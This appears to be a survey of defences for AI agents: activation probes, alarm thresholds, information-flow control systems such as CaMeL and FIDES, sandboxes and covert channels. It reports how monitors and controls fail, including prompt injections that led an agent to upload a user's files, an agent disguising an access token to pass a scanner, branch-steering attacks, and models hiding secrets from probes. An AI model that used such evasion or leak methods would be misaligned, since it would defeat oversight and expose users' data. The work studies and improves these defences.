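Researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to identify because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The tests added very long prompts, of which the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and disguised requests that were not in the training data.

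| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Newly disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring tokens | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Probe that averages over short windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

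The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over every token. Suppose 50 tokens of an attack score +10 each and ordinary tokens score −1 each. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5 and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest scores solves this problem, but a very long prompt is likely to contain a few harmless tokens with high scores. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest average. It handled long prompts well without being trained on them. Training on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

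No design solved the other problems. The chosen probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over 40% of the newly disguised ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of both, but it wrongly flagged 14% of short, legitimate security questions, compared with 7% for the probe.

Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with Flash. They accepted the probe's verdict when its score was very low or very high, and sent only the cases in between to Flash. This cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Like other cascades, it misses any attack that the first stage confidently clears, because Flash never receives it.

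Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The study covers only what users send to the model, so it does not test whether a probe can detect when an agent goes wrong partway through a task.

### Probe scores and alarms on agents

An operator needs a threshold that produces few false alarms, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that one exists. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested this on an agent running on Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Just after the agent read a tool result containing a malicious instruction, a probe had to predict whether the agent would obey it.

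Gao ran each case ten times and set a threshold intended to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual runs, but at that threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Each harmless run was another chance for a false alarm, so running each case ten times pushed the threshold up.

Gao set another probe's threshold to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, but the probe raised them in 18.7% of the test cases because these differed from the cases used to set the threshold. The ten runs were a stress test with a small sample, so the results don't show how often probes fail in ordinary use.

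Setting a threshold for a very low false-positive rate also takes a lot of data. Suppose an operator collects m harmless cases and puts the threshold just above the highest score among them. If that threshold would really flag a share α of harmless cases, the chance of seeing none above it is (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than α, the operator needs

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

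This gives 59 cases for a rate of 5% and about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. The cases have to be independent and resemble those the monitor will be used on. One of Gao's tests had only 23 cases, too few to set a threshold.

Gao also found a clear benefit from adding a probe to a word-based monitor. In a test on high-stakes requests, the probe raised recall from 38% to 64% at the threshold intended to give 5% false alarms. AUROC rose only from 0.940 to 0.957, so AUROC can understate an improvement as well as hide a failure.

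### Do probes close the gap?

Activations contain no information beyond what is in the text and the model, and as Gao points out, anyone with both could recompute them. A probe helps because it uses the stronger model's interpretation of the text, whereas a small guard model has to interpret the text itself, with less ability. Ball and colleagues' proofs about prompt filters assume no access to the model's internals, so they don't rule out a reliable probe that uses little compute, but nobody has proved that such a probe would be reliable.

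A probe can benefit from the model's understanding of encoded text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes on a Llama model did little better than chance when harmful text was in a code that the model could not read. After the model learned to read such codes, the probes reached an AUROC of up to 98.85% without being retrained. A probe may therefore detect the meaning of an encoded message that the agent understands, even if a pattern-matching monitor cannot decode it.

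But a probe can miss the harm in a text that the model understands. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar codes. Adding one family of codes to the training data helped significantly, and adding more families helped further. The operator still has to anticipate some of the variety in codes, but not every code.

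Probes can also learn the same surface cues as weaker monitors. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that seemed to detect malicious requests relied mainly on trigger words and how instructions were phrased. In one comparison, accuracy was at least 99% on four sets of malicious prompts, but between 18% and 37% on versions that controlled for these cues. A linear probe gives weight to whatever separates its training examples, so if all the harmful ones share a format, it can separate them by format alone.

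More varied training data can help probes work on new examples. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect when an agent has read an injected instruction. Probes trained on small datasets quickly did well on the training examples but did worse on new ones, and larger datasets narrowed the difference.

It also matters whether a probe needs the activations from when the agent acted. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained small add-ons to judge whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer. The add-ons read the internal states of four open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained others on the states the same model produced when it reread the exchange in a different form.

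| What the add-on learned from | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| The original states | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| The same text in a different chat format | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| A paraphrase | 0.87 to 0.91 |

The original states had a small but consistent advantage, which was often larger when paraphrasing the question changed the model's behavior. In most cases, an operator who had saved only the text could rerun it through the same model and lose little. The models gave one-word answers with no written reasoning, so the result may not carry over to agents on long tasks.

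Rereading still requires access to the model itself. Companies such as Anthropic and Google can attach probes to their own models, but their customers usually can't. The study of injected instructions suggests that a small open model could serve as a substitute. When other agents' traces were run through an open model with 8 billion parameters, a probe on that model did about as well as probes trained on the agents' own models. This is encouraging for prompt injection, which is often simple enough for a small model to handle. On a task beyond the small model's ability, the monitor would again be weaker than the agent.

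Even with full access to a model's internals, a probe can miss what the model is hiding. Westphal and colleagues trained models that hid secrets from probes. A probe may also miss an overeager agent that isn't hiding anything. If the agent sincerely takes a vague remark as permission to delete something, its internal states may contain the same mistaken judgement about consent that caused most of auto mode's misses.

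## Which protections do not depend on recognising the content?

Regular expressions, guard models and probes all have to recognise something harmful. An operator can instead limit what the agent can reach and where its data can go. An agent with no access to the payroll database can't leak a salary from it, however it words its output. The proofs about weak filters don't apply to these limits, because they don't depend on what the text says.

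### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and restricts where data with that label can go. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) adapts it to agents in a system called FIDES.

One kind of label lists the people who may read the data. The tool that fetches a document attaches the label. When a language model writes something new, the system can't tell exactly which inputs influenced it, so it assumes that all of them did. Only people who may read every input may read the result:

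readers(output) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

Before a tool sends anything, ordinary software checks that every recipient is on the list.

Suppose an agent at a company handles a customer's complaint:

| Step | Who may read the result |
|---|---|
| Fetch the customer's record | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| Fetch the support ticket | Ben, Chloe, Dev |
| Summarise both | Ben, Chloe |
| Translate the summary into Polish | Ben, Chloe |

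The agent can email the translation to Chloe but not to an outside address. Dev can't receive it either, because it draws on the record as well as the ticket. The summary may say only that a long-standing client fell behind on her payments during an illness, so a pattern-matching monitor would find no name or number in it. The exit rule still stops it, because the rule compares two lists of people and doesn't depend on the text. Encoding the translation wouldn't get it past the rule, since the encoded version would have the same label.

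FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything that draws on an untrusted source is untrusted. An agent may take a consequential action, such as sending money, only if the decision to act and the details of the action rest on trusted data. This rule targets prompt injection. The rule about who may read data would not stop an attacker from steering the agent, but it would limit what the attacker could learn.

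How an operator combines these rules matters if the agent itself misbehaves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent send data out if either the recipients are allowed to read it or the decision came from a trusted context. The second condition lets a user deliberately share a confidential file. But it assumes that the planning model is trustworthy, and an agent with its own goal could use it too. Stopping that agent requires the stricter rule in the example.

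### CaMeL

Labels leave an agent able to do very little once its model has read an untrusted email, because everything the model writes afterwards is untrusted too. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models, and in 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL on this idea. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

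Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. A planning model is given the request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, has a second model extract the payee and amount, and makes the payment. The second model has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks every tool call against a policy. If the email contains an instruction to make another payment, the planning model never receives it, so the program doesn't change.

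The email can still change the values. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) examines the same task by comparing an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. If an invoice makes the agent pay twice or delete an email, the agent fails, because no invoice could make the reference agent do that. If an instruction in the invoice makes the agent change the payee, the agent passes, because an ordinary invoice naming that payee would have had the same effect. A fixed plan therefore doesn't protect the user from a fraudulent invoice. The operator also needs a rule that the payee must come from a trusted source, which CaMeL's policies can express.

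### What the protection costs

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, along with hundreds of prompt-injection attempts. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, ran CaMeL on it using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
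| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed less than half as many tasks and used more than seven times as many tokens. AgentSys, the researchers' own system, also keeps raw tool results away from the main agent. It avoids most of the loss by letting the agent adapt its plan, but it can't offer the same guarantee because it relies on a language model to judge whether some actions are safe.

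Better models still complete fewer tasks when they run under CaMeL. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes tests of CaMeL with four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks. The models completed 13 to 17 tasks with CaMeL's policies off and 4 to 6 with them on. The split between planning and reading was in place both times, so the policies accounted for much of the loss.

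All four models also resisted every injection with the policies off, so these attacks no longer show what the policies add. The researchers therefore simulated a worst case in their own system, ELBA, by making the part of the agent that read an injected instruction obey it. Without policies, the system resisted 58–85% of injections, depending on the model. With policies, it resisted all of them, but task completion fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

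CaMeL does worst when the agent can't plan the whole task in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan partway through. They wrote 60 tasks that all require one, such as a purchase that turns out to need a login code. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison, while GPT-4o with no defence completed 53%. CaMeL also let no attacks through, but that is easy for an agent that completes no tasks. Several of the AgentDyn researchers also worked on AgentSys and have developed rival defences, though the reason for CaMeL's failure is clear from its design.

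Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to flow control, because many real agents without it must ask a person before each consequential action. They counted those requests on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini. An ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without needing approval, while their own agent, which knows the flow rules and plans around them, completed 59.1%. People could also review each request more carefully if they received fewer.

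### When the plan has branches

Some plans have to depend on what the agent finds. For example, an agent might send a clinic's supplier message A if a patient has diabetes and message B if not. Neither message contains the diagnosis, but a supplier who knows the plan can infer it from which message arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that labels are insufficient for some plans if they track data but not the choices that depend on it.

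SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, labels choices as well as data. With flow control on, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Many legitimate tasks require acting on outside information, which the rules restrict. FIDES does not control these indirect flows because Costa and colleagues judged that blocking them all would be too restrictive.

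Attackers can also exploit the branches in a plan. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has to react to what appears there, so *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model write branches for every situation it expected. An attacker can alter what the agent sees so that it takes a harmful branch the plan already allows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that this worked in 87.8% of 74 test cases against a CaMeL-based design, almost as often as against an ordinary agent (90.5%). Limiting the values and destinations that each branch could use cut the attack's success rate to zero and preserved 97% of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks.

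### Sandboxes, restricted connections and hidden credentials

Simpler measures restrict the agent's surroundings without tracking individual pieces of data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three, including a sandbox, which is a closed environment that limits which files and programs an agent can use. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and blocks network access by default. The sandbox cut requests for the user's permission by 84%.

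Outbound restrictions limit which internet addresses the agent can contact. Credential isolation keeps passwords and keys outside the sandbox. For example, Anthropic's office assistant, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives only a limited token that an administrator can revoke separately. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the agent disguised an access token to get it past a scanner. An agent can't do this with isolated credentials because it never receives them.

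Anthropic also reports failures:

- **An approved destination carried data out.** Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The outbound check approved the address without checking whose account it was. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own token.
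- **Code ran too early.** In three reported cases, Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project.
- **A user passed on the attack.** In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent out credentials in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Monitors that compare actions with the user's wishes had nothing to flag, because the request came from the user. Keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the connection would have stopped it.
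- **Isolation hid the agent from defenders.** Customers' security software couldn't see inside the virtual machine, so administrators had to rely on logs they retrieved afterwards.

Anthropic found that the standard sandboxing tools worked and that its own additions failed. These incidents come from one company, so they don't show how often containment fails. But they show that approving an address lets the agent use every function available there, including ones the operator never considered.

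### Labels that spread too far

Access restrictions can accumulate as an agent reads more documents, a problem security researchers call label creep. In the complaint example, only Ben and Chloe could read the translation. If the agent also reads a contract open only to Ana and Ben, its next summary is open only to Ben. If it then reads a document that excludes Ben, nobody may read what it writes next.

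Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated information-flow control in groups of agents that share a task. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it. This share fell when agents could contact each other directly instead of through intermediaries, when more agents divided the work, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. However, direct connections take a lot of work to supervise, because the number of links rises from 10 among five fully connected agents to 190 among 20.

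Even the ideal arrangement could not prevent label creep. The simulation used random tasks and no language models, so it is weak evidence of how large the problem is in real systems. The researchers conclude that operators also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. FIDES can do this for answers that carry little information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy can allow it even where it would block a paragraph.

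### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied how a program might leak data through permitted behaviour long before language models existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to keep it from reaching the program's owner. The program could leave the data in a file, encode it in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it uses the computer while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson called the last method a covert channel because nobody designed it to carry information.

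Forbidding the program from calling any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered this impractical. The customer could instead set the bill's size and the program's effect on the system, though enforcing this might take a lot of resources. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

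Agents have similar channels. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, lists the timing of requests, the length of outputs, whether the agent makes a call at all, and which of several legitimate phrasings it chooses. The design sends requests in fixed time windows, pads outputs to standard sizes and restricts sensitive replies to templates. It aims to make the remaining channels too slow to be useful, not to eliminate them.

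How slowly an agent must reply depends on the secret being protected. If an agent can choose among four fixed replies, each reply can carry two bits, so it could leak the 50 or so bits of a card number in 25 replies. At one reply an hour, that takes about a day. That rate may be acceptable for protecting a large database but not for a single password.

### What monitors are still for

An agent can do harm without breaking any of these rules, for example by deleting the wrong file in its own project folder or misunderstanding what the user wants. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that flow control doesn't prevent such mistakes. Flow control also treats the user as trusted, so it does little to stop a user who asks for something harmful within their own permissions. Judging these cases requires a monitor that understands the task, which is why Anthropic uses auto mode as an extra layer rather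 than a replacement for a sandbox.

Monitors can also help assign labels. A company database may already record who can read each entry, but a spreadsheet an employee uploads may have no such record. A detector can label it before the agent can reword it. This is easier than checking the agent's output, but detectors miss plenty of personal data even in ordinary text, and anything left unlabelled would pass every later check.

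A stateful monitor can track the channels that the rules leave open. The rules may allow each of fifty yes-or-no questions about one customer's record, but together the answers could reveal as much information as a card number contains. The monitor can flag an agent for asking fifty questions while handling a routine complaint, without decoding the answers.
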